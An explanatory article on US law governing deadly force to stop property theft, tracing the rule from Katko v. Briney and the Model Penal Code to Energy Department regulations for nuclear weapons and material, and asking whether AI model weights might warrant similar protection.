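# Deadly force to prevent theft of property vital to national security

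## The ordinary rule against killing to protect property

In the United States, a person generally may not kill someone merely to stop a theft. The rule binds both private owners and hired guards, however valuable the property is. Federal regulations make exceptions for a short list of property, chiefly nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them, which armed guards may defend by shooting a thief who has threatened nobody. Whether the files that make up an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system belong on that list is unsettled.

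If an unarmed thief is driving off with a truckload of gold bars and nobody is in the way, a guard may shout, shut the gate, follow the truck and call the police, but may not shoot the driver. The rule is different if the truck is carrying plutonium out of a United States Energy Department nuclear site. Under the department's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of arrest authority* (2014), the guard must still try or rule out every lesser means. If those fail, the guard may fire, and the clause on nuclear material, which FindLaw reproduces, does not require that the thief have a weapon.

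Monetary value does not explain the difference. The same department's officers guard the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, which is worth billions of dollars. The current rule for those officers, in eCFR's *Exercise of arrest authority*, allows deadly force only against an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm to the officer or to someone at the reserve. The rule has no clause for protecting the oil, so an officer there, like the guard with the gold, may not use deadly force just to stop a thief from siphoning off crude.

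### The rule in civil and criminal law

The two texts American lawyers usually cite for the ordinary rule both come from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Its Restatement (Second) of Torts summarizes the judge-made law of civil wrongs, so it bears on whether a shooter owes the thief damages. Section 77, reprinted in CALI's free casebook *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, lets a possessor use reasonable force to stop an intrusion on land or goods, provided the force is "not intended or likely to cause death or serious bodily harm". The possessor must also reasonably believe that nothing less will work, and must first ask the intruder to stop, unless asking would be useless or too slow.

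The usual starting point for deciding whether the shooter has committed a crime is the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures that the Institute adopted in 1962. According to its foreword, it influenced 34 state criminal codes at least in part. Section 3.06 permits force that the defender believes "immediately necessary" to prevent a thief from carrying off movable property. It permits deadly force only if the defender believes that someone is trying to dispossess him of his dwelling without any claim of right to it, or is attempting arson, burglary, robbery or some other felonious theft or destruction. In the second case, it also requires either that the criminal has used or threatened deadly force, or that resisting by milder means would expose the defender or someone else present to a substantial danger of serious injury.

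That last condition leaves more room for deadly force than summaries of the Code usually suggest. According to a criminal law textbook on Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Code and most states never authorize deadly force to protect property other than the home. That is a fair description of the law in most states. Under the Code's wording, though, a lawyer for the guard with the gold could argue that the only way to stop the truck without shooting was to climb onto it while it was moving, which might well have killed the guard. The argument may fail, but the text does not rule it out, and it would depend on the danger to the guard, not the value of the gold. Maine's wording is plainer. Under the Maine Legislature's *Use of force in property offenses*, a person may use reasonable nondeadly force to prevent a taking or to retake the goods immediately afterwards, but any right to use deadly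 force must come from other sections of the criminal code.

A few states allow more, notably Texas. Its *Penal Code* permits deadly force to prevent a theft at night or to stop the thief from escaping with the property. The defender must reasonably believe either that the property cannot be protected or recovered by any other means, or that milder force would carry a substantial risk of death or serious injury.

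### Katko v. Briney

Law students usually learn the rule from Katko v. Briney, a 1971 Iowa Supreme Court case. Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse that had been empty for years. Over about a decade, trespassers broke its windows and took household items. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and posted signs. In June 1967, after another break-in, they wired a 20-gauge shotgun to a bedroom door so that opening the door would fire it. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it toward the legs at his wife's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant who thought the house was abandoned, climbed in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. The shot tore away much of his right leg above the ankle, and he spent 40 days in the hospital.

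Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and received a $50 fine and a suspended jail term. He also sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge had told the jurors that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury, even against someone who is breaking the law. The judge said a spring gun would be lawful only against someone who was committing a felony that was violent or punishable by death, or who was endangering human life, and that breaking and entering is not a violent felony.

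The Iowa Supreme Court approved those instructions, relying on section 85 of the first Restatement of Torts, under which an owner may not do with a machine what he could not lawfully do in person. The gun was unlawful because Edward Briney would have had no right to shoot Katko over the jars if he had been in the bedroom himself. For that reason, this booby-trap case has also become an authority on people who defend property in person.

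Justice Larson argued in dissent that the jury never properly decided whether the Brineys meant to hit anyone, since both said they only wanted to scare intruders off, and that a burglar should not collect punitive damages. Larson did not argue that owners may shoot people to protect property such as fruit jars. The Brineys had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay the judgment. According to CALI, the public outcry led to "Briney Bills" in various states to strengthen the right of self-defense, some of which failed to pass. A court struck down at least one as unconstitutional.

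### Reasons for the rule

The Iowa court quoted the main reason for the rule from the first Restatement. Human life and limb matter so much, both to the person concerned and to society, that they outweigh a possessor's interest in keeping people away from his land and goods. The rule ranks kinds of interest, so goods never outweigh a life, however much they are worth. The thief's life counts too, which many people find hard to accept, and which explains much of the anger over Katko.

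An owner can also often recover property or its value. A New Mexico opinion on NMOneSource, the state's legal database, quotes an older case in which the court advised an owner facing a mere trespass to yield and "appeal to the courts for redress" rather than kill. The same opinion also quotes an Arkansas case that gives a wider right to kill someone who sets out to commit a known felony "by violence or surprise", so the common law was not always lenient toward thieves. The possibility of recovery is a fairly weak reason on its own, because many stolen goods are never found and many thieves could not pay for them. But the worst outcome of losing the gold is a very large financial loss, which an insurer can cover.

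The shooter may also have misread the scene. The man loading the truck may be a relief driver with the wrong paperwork, or may honestly believe that the goods are his. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a defender who sincerely but carelessly believes that force is necessary loses the defense against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough. This gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help a driver who has already been shot. If the shooter had called the police instead, the mistake would only have inconvenienced the driver.

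The first two of these reasons are weaker when the property is plutonium. If a thief could turn it into a bomb, shooting him and letting him escape both put lives at risk, and no court could compensate the bomb's victims. The risk of mistake is unchanged, because a guard at a nuclear site can misjudge a stranger as easily as a guard at a bullion depot can.

### Deadly force, necessity, proportionality and imminence

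Deadly force is force likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #66* notes that a person can use it without intending or causing a serious injury. The Brineys' gun was therefore still a deadly device after they lowered the barrel. The Model Penal Code defines deadly force by whether the shooter intended to cause death or serious harm, or knew there was a substantial risk of it, and expressly includes purposely firing at a vehicle that the shooter believes to be occupied. A guard who fires at the tires of the gold truck is using deadly force, but one who draws a pistol only to frighten the driver is not.

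Deadly force is necessary only when no lesser force would reasonably provide the same protection. If a guard can stop a truck by dropping a barrier across the road, shooting the driver is unnecessary, even if the truck is full of plutonium. The Energy Department's exception keeps this requirement.

A shooting can be necessary to protect property and still be disproportionate, because proportionality requires that the harm prevented be grave enough to justify the harm inflicted. Perhaps only a gun would have kept Katko away from the fruit jars, but ruining his leg was too great a harm to inflict to protect them. As early as 1926, Bohlen and Burns wrote in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* that the force a possessor may use varies with the nature of the intrusion and the intruder's resistance. That does not mean that sufficiently valuable property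 would justify a killing. The American Law Institute's *Defense of Actor’s Interest in Possession of Land and Personal Property*, a 2020 draft for the third Restatement, requires in one clause that force be reasonably proportionate to the value of the interest at stake, and in the next rules out means intended or likely to cause death or serious injury. The Institute's members had not yet considered the draft, but its structure matches the older rule, under which more valuable property may justify more force, up to a fixed limit.

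A threat is imminent when it is ready to be carried out. In McMurrey Corp. v. Yawn, a Texas case about a fatal shooting included in the CALI casebook, the court held that earlier threats do not justify a killing unless the person who made them does something at the time that shows an intention to act on them. A man who promises on Friday to kill his neighbor does not pose an imminent threat until he does something like reach for a gun on Saturday. Cases are harder when the harm is some way off but the chance to prevent it may soon be gone. If a kidnapper has locked someone in a cellar and plans to kill the captive next week, the captive's only opening to fight back may come today. A strict test of time would forbid deadly force at that moment, while a test of circumstances might allow it. The Model Penal Code leans toward the second approach, since it requires that force be immediately necessary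 rather than that the injury be about to happen. The difference matters a great deal for nuclear theft, because the thief may still be months away from a usable weapon when the guard has a last chance to stop the theft at the gate.

### Threats, flight and the taking itself

People arguing about shooting thieves often confuse three situations that the law treats separately. One is the defense of a person. If a thief stealing gold points a pistol at a guard, the guard may shoot in self-defense, and may also shoot to protect a bystander. The guard would have the same right if the thief were not stealing anything.

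Once the thief is running away, the rules on arrest apply. Under section 3.07 of the Model Penal Code, only a peace officer, or someone helping one, may use deadly force to make an arrest, and only for a felony. The officer or helper must believe that the shooting puts no innocent person at substantial risk, and that either the crime involved the use or threat of deadly force or the suspect is likely to kill or seriously injure someone if the arrest is delayed. An unarmed thief running off with a gold bar does not meet these conditions. The Supreme Court set a similar constitutional limit for police in Tennessee v. Garner (1985).

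The remaining case is a thief who has threatened nobody and is still in the act. The ordinary rule forbids deadly force just to stop the theft, and the nuclear rules change that. A general provision of the Code, Section 3.07(5), could cover some of these thefts. It allows deadly force to prevent a crime if the defender believes both that there is a substantial risk that this person will kill or seriously injure someone unless stopped, and that shooting puts no innocent person at substantial risk. A guard might well believe that of someone stealing plutonium. But the guard would have to form that belief about a particular stranger, perhaps in a few seconds, and might later have to defend it in court.

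### Nuclear material, model weights and the property exception

Special nuclear material is the legal name for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Isotopes are forms of the same element with different atomic masses. Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, but it makes up less than one percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The material can fuel a reactor or, in suitable form and quantity, a bomb. Regulators grade it by quantity and by how easily someone could use it in a weapon, with Category I at the top and Category II next. A federal definition on FindLaw gives a formula for the amount that counts as Category I:

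grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

Under this formula, five kilograms of uranium-235 or two kilograms of plutonium are enough. As solid metal, that much plutonium would be smaller than a tennis ball, and one person could carry it out by hand.

Model weights are a file of learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run an AI model. Developers produce them by training, a long and expensive process in which computers adjust the numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. Someone who steals the file gets the result without doing that work. Even the ordinary rule is hard to apply to weights, because Section 3.06 of the Model Penal Code concerns the carrying away of "tangible, movable property". That describes a stolen hard drive, but it does not obviously describe a file that a hacker has copied over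 a network.

A property exception is a rule that allows deadly force to stop the theft or sabotage of specified property without separate proof that the intruder is about to hurt someone. The Energy Department has one for nuclear weapons and special nuclear material, and the Defense Department has one for vital assets and inherently dangerous property. Under such a rule, the guard doesn't have to make the judgment that section 3.07(5) would require, because officials have already made it for the whole class of property. In a footnote to its rule, which Chan Robles reproduces, the Energy Department says it considers the listed offenses to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm. By that reasoning, the exception still rests on danger to people, and a guard may shoot to protect plutonium because people could be hurt if it were stolen.

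## How fear of nuclear theft in the 1970s led to armed protection

In the early 1970s, the idea took hold in the United States that stolen plutonium endangers people in distant cities as well as the guards at the gate. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons and regulated private nuclear companies, had relied mainly on bookkeeping. Plants measured special nuclear material as it came in and went out, and recorded the difference as material unaccounted for. Some difference was inevitable because no measurement is exact. *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), a law review article on nuclear security and civil liberties, reports that the commission's limit on this difference was 0.5 percent for plutonium.

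Bookkeeping can't stop armed robbers, who don't need to hide their theft. As Ayres pointed out, it can also miss an employee who steals a little at a time. At a plant handling a metric ton of plutonium, an accounting error of 0.5 percent is five kilograms, more than twice today's Category I threshold.

### Theodore Taylor and the homemade bomb

The best-known warning about nuclear theft came from Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer. Taylor stated in *Declaration of Dr. Theodore B. Taylor* that he worked on nuclear explosives at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1949 to 1956 and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission on safeguards, the measures that keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands. In *The Curve of Binding Energy*, the journalist McPhee (1974) credited him with designing the largest-yield fission bomb ever exploded and the Davy Crockett, which weighed less than 50 pounds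 and was the smallest of its time.

McPhee's profile of Taylor first ran in The New Yorker in December 1973. Time's *Bombs in Gilead?* summarized the profile's thesis that one fairly skilled technician could make a fission bomb with easily obtained equipment and easily stolen uranium-235 or plutonium. The bomb would fit in a Volkswagen and perhaps a golf bag.

Taylor made the argument more formally with Mason Willrich, a law professor at the University of Virginia, in *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* (1974), which grew out of a Ford Foundation energy study. They estimated that a crude bomb would require about ten kilograms of plutonium oxide, a powder used in making reactor fuel, and a good deal of ordinary high explosive. They thought a few people, or conceivably one, could design and build it within several weeks. It would probably explode with the force of at least 100 tons of chemical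 explosive, far less than the Hiroshima bomb but far more than a car bomb.

The physicist William Higinbotham, who worked on safeguards at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reviewed both books in November 1974 in *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile*. He thought Taylor had largely refuted the view, which some people still held, that a dissident group could not make a weapon even if it had the material. He also noted that the commission had presented similar information for years in dry technical papers. Nobody had tested the claim by building such a bomb, and a small competent team is much more plausible than Time's lone technician. But if either could succeed, protecting the material mattered more than keeping the design secret.

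Neither Taylor nor Willrich opposed nuclear power. They thought adequate protection was possible at modest cost if the government planned for it before the industry expanded. Higinbotham told a German friend that *Der Spiegel* must have quoted them out of context when it used their book against the industry.

### Apollo, Munich and the Rosenbaum report

An older case suggested that a large theft might already have happened. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation processed highly enriched uranium for the government at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that roughly 90 kilograms, many times the Category I threshold, was missing beyond what known losses could explain. Some officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons program, but the company's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion and prosecutors never charged anyone. Much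 of the uranium may have ended up in the plant's pipes, floors and waste. The case is therefore weak evidence of theft, but better evidence that the plant's records were not accurate enough to distinguish theft from processing losses.

Then, in September 1972, members of the Palestinian group Black September seized Israeli athletes and coaches at the Munich Olympics. Eleven Israelis and a West German police officer died. The attack gave security planners a vivid example of a small group of armed people who would take on a state in public and accept that they would probably die. A fence and a watchman with a revolver would not have stopped them. The attack did not involve nuclear material, and it had no bearing on how hard a bomb is to build.

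In 1974 a panel of consultants led by David Rosenbaum told the commission that its safeguards were inadequate. Senator Abraham Ribicoff made their report public that spring. The panel thought that accurate instructions for making a bomb were spreading, and that the only substantial problem left for a group that wanted to build one was getting the nuclear material. It urged the commission to plan for as many as fifteen highly trained attackers, a few of them insiders. Like Taylor, the panel considered bomb-making the easy part, so stopping such a group depended almost entirely on guards, vaults and trucks. *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had also described problems with the commission's program.

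### Doubts about whether terrorists wanted mass deaths

It was less clear whether anyone wanted to do these things than whether they could, and Higinbotham thought motive was the question really open to argument. He wrote that history was no guide and that everyone agreed an attack was unlikely, but that a successful one could be very serious.

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1975 that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than mass deaths. They staged bombings and hijackings to win attention and concessions, he thought, and killing a city's population would alienate their supporters, split the group and provoke a crushing response. Jenkins thought nuclear terrorism was possible, but he expected hoaxes, threats and sabotage to appeal to terrorists more than a homemade bomb.

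Jenkins's argument fitted most of the terrorism of the time, including Munich, where the attackers took hostages and demanded the release of prisoners. Later attacks fitted it less well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, and Jenkins came to accept that some groups did want many people dead. Even in 1975, the argument was a better guide to what most groups would do than to what the most extreme group might do, and one extreme group would be enough to carry out a mass killing. A guard also has no way of knowing which kind of thief he is facing.

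### The first written permission to shoot

On December 10, 1974, weeks before Congress abolished it in a reorganization of the nuclear agencies, the Atomic Energy Commission approved a new part of its internal security handbook, Appendix 2401 of the AEC Manual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), which took over regulating private plants, included the text in a packet it sent to an industry group.

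In the appendix, the commission promised to "support" a guard who used a firearm in response to several kinds of incident, including the actual or attempted theft of special nuclear material. The thief did not have to be armed, and no one had to be in immediate danger. But a guard was not authorized to fire if lesser means reasonably appeared sufficient at the time.

The commission went further for nuclear weapons, expecting guards to fire "with the intent of hitting and if necessary, killing" if that was the minimum force needed to prevent theft or destruction. It cited the effect on public safety and national operations if someone stole or sabotaged a weapon.

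A guard was not to shoot a lone intruder entering a security area unless the intruder used violence to get in or appeared to have a gun, explosives or something else that could cause serious harm. If several people tried to enter, the guard could fire after reasonably inferring that they meant to hurt someone or steal nuclear material, but again only if lesser means would fail. The guard could also fire at a thief escaping with special nuclear material.

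This is the earliest permission to shoot a nuclear thief with a known date and wording, though it may not have been the first. The Defense Department had a blunter directive for its own nuclear weapons, which called for "all possible actions", including deadly force, to prevent unauthorized access or seizure. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff quoted it in 1976, in pages reproduced in the 1980 packet, but the excerpt does not date it. The staff dated the department's general directive on force by security personnel to November 27, 1974. However, *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (1992), which reissued that general directive, lists the earlier version as dating from May 10, 1969. Officials probably revised the 1969 directive in 1974. The record does not show whether the 1969 version already let soldiers shoot to protect nuclear weapons. If it did, the military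 permission is at least five years older than the civilian one.

Public alarm may have led to the permission, since the handbook came a year after McPhee's articles and some months after the Rosenbaum report. The timing doesn't prove this, because the commission had already been arming guards under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the 1974 appendix may have restated older instructions more clearly.

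A guard could read in an agency handbook that his employer would support him, but this promise also gave him less protection than it might seem, because the handbook could not change a state's homicide law.

### Guards at private plants

State law was a bigger obstacle for companies that held nuclear material under a government license, because their guards were ordinary private employees. In January 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission issued separate guidance for those companies. *Plant Security Force Duties* (1975) states that special nuclear material "should not be looked upon as ordinary property" and that guards should be prepared to use their firearms rather than permit its theft. The commission said it would consider a company policy forbidding deadly force in all circumstances contrary to the purpose of having armed guards. But it told companies to use force only as far as state law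 allowed.

The guidance also required the guard force to be able to stop one or two armed people, or an unarmed group, from stealing anything. Against an armed group up to the size of a military squad, the guards had to hold out long enough for the police to stop the theft or promptly recover the material. This was much less demanding than stopping the Rosenbaum panel's fifteen attackers outright.

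Many people doubted that private guards could manage even that, and some proposed a federal force instead. *Issues Related to Choosing a Guard Force Structure* (1975), by Higinbotham, Weinstock and colleagues at Brookhaven, examined the choice, and Congress ordered the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report on it. The commission's staff compared private and federal guards on 16 criteria, including fitness, motivation and chain of command in a crisis. The summary of their *Security Agency Study* (1976) concluded that properly trained and certified private guards could be as effective as federal ones. A federal force for an industry of 150 reactors and 10 fuel plants might need 6,000 guards and 1,000 support staff, while the commission then employed about 2,250 people. A force just for shipments would need fewer than 500.

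Much depended on whether guards were "properly trained." GAO visited nuclear power plants at about this time and found that some recruits had started work after as little as four hours of training, annual turnover was as high as 48 percent, and some guards did poorly in drills. The main concern at those plants was sabotage, because their low-enriched fuel is of little use for a bomb. The findings are therefore only a rough guide to conditions at the plants that held weapons-grade material, but they help explain why critics wanted federal officers.

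A guard could almost always use deadly force if thieves attacked or threatened him. But in the pages of the study that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduced in 1980, the staff thought a guard was unlikely to have authority to use it against apparently unarmed people suspected only of having plutonium without permission. They said that whether private guards should have a rule like the Pentagon's was a difficult question beyond the scope of their study. They recommended only that the government clarify the law, which they thought it could do as easily for private guards as for federal ones.

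Private guards were also limited in the weapons they could carry. Guards at a typical plant carried .38 caliber revolvers and could get shotguns, while the Pentagon required troops guarding nuclear weapons to have rifles such as the M-14 or M-16. Private guards would have needed new federal legislation to carry automatic weapons, and shipment escorts had to comply with the gun laws of every state they crossed.

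In August 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave a narrower answer to the question about unarmed thieves than the 1975 guidance had. Companies had to instruct guards to prevent or impede theft, using force only in proportion to the force directed at them. The commission explained that the rule did not call on guards to use force against an intruder who used none. Deadly force was for self-defense and the defense of others, and the decision to use it belonged to the guard, not to his supervisor or employer. The commission thought existing law was enough.

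Uhrig, of the utility Florida Power & Light, disagreed in *Domestic Safeguards in the Nuclear Industry* (1979), arguing that the requirement to defend plants with deadly force had an inadequate legal basis and was vague about pursuing and detaining intruders. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, asked for a federal law to protect guards. The commission's chairman, John Ahearne, replied in June 1980 that nobody had clearly established the need for one. Federal law therefore gave guards at private plants no right to shoot a thief who threatened nobody, even though they had a duty to stop thieves.

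The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards to Prevent Theft* (1988), a letter to companies holding the most sensitive material, still tied deadly force to an immediate threat of death or severe injury, though the threat could be to members of the public. It listed five situations that would warrant deadly force, each involving a violent assault, visible weapons or explosives. Guards did not have to leave cover or wait for attackers to shoot first. An unarmed employee driving away with plutonium does not fit any of the five situations. To justify shooting him, a guard would have to argue that a bomb not yet built is an immediate threat to the public.

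### Civil liberties in a plutonium economy

Civil libertarians worried about much more than shootings. The industry proposed to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and recycle it into new fuel, which would have put large amounts of plutonium on the roads and in private factories. Ayres accepted most of Taylor's premises, including that the techniques for making a crude weapon were public, that hardware and chemical suppliers sold everything but the plutonium, and that the weapon might explode with the force of up to a thousand tons of TNT. Thieves could also poison people by scattering plutonium in the air. Because Ayres took the danger seriously, he expected courts and legislatures to allow almost anything in the name of preventing it.

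Ayres began with the workers. A 1974 amendment let the government investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to plutonium. At the Kerr-McGee plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, the company had already made employees take lie detector tests, which asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had slept with a colleague. The company moved those who refused to menial jobs. Outside the plants, Ayres expected infiltration and wiretapping of suspect groups. After a theft, he foresaw searches of whole cities, because a judge who refused a warrant might be responsible for a catastrophe, and perhaps martial law. He thought no system would stop every theft, so the country might give up its freedoms and still suffer the disaster.

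John Barton, a law professor at Stanford, studied the same problem for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, and Stanford hosted a conference on it that October at the commission's request. According to the commission, the participants concluded that what guards did would affect civil liberties far more than whether they worked for the government or a company. The commission's staff used this to support their view that civil liberties should not decide the choice between federal and private guards. That was a fair answer to the question Congress had asked, but it did not address Ayres's question of whether the country should have a plutonium industry at all.

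Ayres's concern for civil liberties also supports the use of deadly force, because the worse the search after a theft would be, the stronger the reason to stop the thief before he escapes, by shooting him if necessary. Ayres's own solution was to weigh the loss of liberty before allowing plutonium to be recycled, so that there would be less of it to steal. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial recycling, mainly for fear that other countries would use the technology to make weapons. The United States never developed a plutonium economy, and most of the measures Ayres feared remained hypothetical.

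### From the 1974 handbook to the 1985 rule

The government still had its own stocks of plutonium and weapons-grade uranium, which passed to the new Energy Department in 1977. *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Materials*, a department order from February 1979, required protection to increase with the amount of material and vary with its type. Category I began at the same amounts as it does today, and Category II began at one kilogram of uranium-235 or 400 grams of plutonium. The Category II threshold is far below the ten kilograms of oxide in Willrich and Taylor's example, presumably because a thief could steal more than once.

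Nuclear weapons and most Category I shipments traveled with armed federal couriers, in special vehicles linked by a nationwide radio network. The Atomic Energy Act allowed these couriers to carry firearms across the country, so they avoided the differing state gun laws that hampered private escorts.

The military published its version of the shooting rules first, in an April 1983 Army regulation on the use of force by its police and guards (Department of the Army, 1983). *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* lets a commander designate property or information as vital to national security only if its loss, damage or compromise would seriously harm national security or an essential defense mission.

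The legal position of the Energy Department's guards was still causing problems. *Protective Force Legal Issues* (Rich, 1984), a paper by a department official, described "some controversy" over lethal weapons, the arrest of nonviolent demonstrators and what guards could do away from their sites. Rich thought the security staff had to put their protective mission first when legal requirements seemed to conflict.

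On July 31, 1985, the Department of Energy published *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers*, the rule that still lets its guards shoot to stop the theft of nuclear weapons and special nuclear material. The main idea was by then more than ten years old. The rule turned an agency's promise to support its guards into a public federal regulation, issued under the Atomic Energy Act, that a guard could cite in court.

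The rule is also narrower than the 1974 handbook. The handbook covered special nuclear material in any quantity, while the Department of Energy's *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* covers such material only when it comes from a site area or shipment that holds at least a Category II amount. The handbook also supported gunfire to stop the theft of classified information. The department's guards still protect classified documents, but the 1985 rule has no clause that lets them shoot someone merely for stealing one.

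## Energy Department rules for nuclear weapons and special nuclear material

The 1985 rule is still in force as Part 1047 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to the department's officers and to the contractor employees who make up most of the protective force, all of whom carry guns under the Atomic Energy Act. Section 1047.7 allows deadly force only when one mandatory condition is met and at least one of five listed circumstances also exists. Two of the five, which concern nuclear weapons and nuclear material, are the department's property exception.

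### Extreme necessity

The Department of Energy allows deadly force only under "conditions of extreme necessity", when all lesser means have failed or would be unreasonable to try. The rule doesn't explain what "extreme" adds, and the rest of this condition reads like the ordinary requirement of necessity. A guard doesn't have to try lesser means that would be unreasonable. For example, if a thief's truck is ten meters from an open gate, the guard doesn't have to chase it on foot before firing.

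Section 1047.6 covers physical force, one of the lesser means. An officer making an arrest may use force that is reasonable and necessary to catch the offender, prevent an escape or defend someone, but never in response to verbal abuse alone. A guard who can safely tackle an unarmed thief must therefore do that instead of shooting.

The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Program Manual* (2000) required managers to make sure that every armed officer understood this condition. Officers also had to requalify with their firearms every six months. Those who failed twice lost the authority to carry a gun and make arrests, and those who failed twice more after remedial training lost their positions.

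### The five circumstances

Two of the circumstances would be familiar to any private guard. An officer may use deadly force in self-defense if he reasonably believes he is in imminent danger of death or serious bodily harm. He may also use it to prevent a serious offense against other people that puts them in the same kind of danger. The rule's example is using explosives to sabotage an occupied building.

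The clause on nuclear weapons drops the requirement of imminent danger. An officer may use deadly force when it reasonably seems necessary to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device. This applies wherever the weapon is and whether or not the thief is armed.

The clause on special nuclear material covers the same three acts, but only when the material is in an area of a fixed site, or in a shipment, where the officer knows or reasonably believes that at least a Category II quantity is present. An officer who reasonably believes a vault holds that much meets this condition even if the vault turns out to be empty.

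The last circumstance, apprehension, allows an officer to use deadly force to catch someone or stop an escape if he reasonably believes that the person has committed an offense of the kind covered by the other four clauses. He may also do so if the person is using a weapon or explosive to escape, or otherwise shows that he poses a significant threat of death or serious harm unless caught without delay. Read literally, the clause covers a thief who has dropped the plutonium and is running away. The department's footnote treats the listed offenses as significant threats to life, in words close to those of Tennessee v. Garner. But the officer would still have to show extreme necessity, which is difficult when the material is safe and the police could find the thief the next morning.

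The section in the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the officer to give a warning, such as an order to halt, before firing if that is feasible. It prohibits warning shots. The rule does not include a reason for the ban, but a warning shot could hit someone, and other guards who hear it may think that a gunfight has started. Warning shots also fit badly with the main condition, because an officer who has time to fire one may have time to use something less than shooting.

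### Theft, sabotage and unauthorized control

Part 1047 defines "arrest", "contractor" and several other terms, but not "theft", "sabotage" or "unauthorized control", so a guard has to rely on their ordinary meanings. Theft is the easiest of the three to interpret. It includes both an armed raid and an employee with a valid badge walking out with a container under his coat.

Sabotage covers an attacker who does not intend to steal anything. He might set off explosives beside a plutonium store to scatter the plutonium, or damage a weapon so that it would not work.

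A group can take unauthorized control of a weapon or nuclear material without removing or damaging it, for example by breaking into a vault, locking the door and making demands. The group may be able to remove or damage it at any moment, and waiting for them to begin could be disastrous. With a complete weapon, the worry is that they will try to set it off. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a separate order on the weapons themselves, likewise requires protection against "deliberate unauthorized use".

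The phrase is also the loosest of the three. A technician who carries a container into the wrong laboratory has, in a sense, taken control of it without authorization. The condition of extreme necessity protects him from deadly force, because a guard can tell him to put the container down.

### Where Category II begins

Section 1047.7 depends on the term "Category II", but Part 1047 does not define it. An internal order, currently Department of Energy Order 470.7, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), sets the quantities for that category. The department can therefore change when its guards may shoot by revising a table in that order, without issuing a new regulation.

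These are the amounts for the two highest categories, by form of material:

| Form of the material | Plutonium or uranium-233: Category I | Plutonium or uranium-233: Category II | Uranium-235: Category I | Uranium-235: Category II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled weapons and test devices | Any amount | Not used | Any amount | Not used |
| Metal and directly convertible material, including weapon cores and other major components | 2 kg or more | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to under 5 kg |
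| High-grade material, such as oxides, fuel assemblies and strong solutions | 6 kg or more | 2 kg to under 6 kg | 20 kg or more | 6 kg to under 20 kg |
| Low-grade material, such as weak solutions and residues that need extensive reprocessing | Not used | 16 kg or more | Not used | 50 kg or more |

Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is in the lowest category, Category IV, whatever the quantity. A truckload of fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is special nuclear material, but the clause does not allow a guard to shoot someone for stealing it. Highly irradiated material, such as fuel recently removed from a reactor, is also in Category IV, even if it contains many kilograms of plutonium. Its radiation makes it dangerous to steal and hard to process.

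For uranium, the table counts only the uranium-235. Take a disc of uranium metal enriched to 93 percent, alone in a room:

1,080 g × 0.93 = 1,004 g of uranium-235, which is Category II

1,070 g × 0.93 = 995 g of uranium-235, which is Category III

The discs differ by ten grams. If nothing less will work, the material clause allows a guard to shoot to stop the theft of the heavier disc, but not the lighter one. If the heavier disc were uranium oxide with the same uranium-235 content, it would drop to Category IV. For plutonium metal, the threshold is 400 grams, less than two tablespoons.

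The order also adds up different forms, counting a gram of plutonium in a high-grade form such as oxide as a third of a gram of metal. A room with 1.5 kilograms of plutonium metal and 1.8 kilograms in oxide therefore holds the equivalent of 2.1 kilograms of metal, enough for Category I, although neither amount would be enough on its own.

The rule does not explain why permission to shoot begins at Category II rather than Category I, where the amounts are closer to what a bomb needs. The most likely reason is what the department calls roll-up, in which thieves combine several smaller lots. Five lots at the bottom of Category II make a Category I quantity, for both plutonium metal and uranium metal. In 2000 the department already required its highest clearance for guards with access to Category II material that thieves could credibly roll up to Category I. But ten lots of plutonium metal from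 the bottom of Category III would also make a Category I quantity, so roll-up doesn't explain why the line is at 400 grams rather than 200, though officials had to set a fixed line somewhere for guards to follow.

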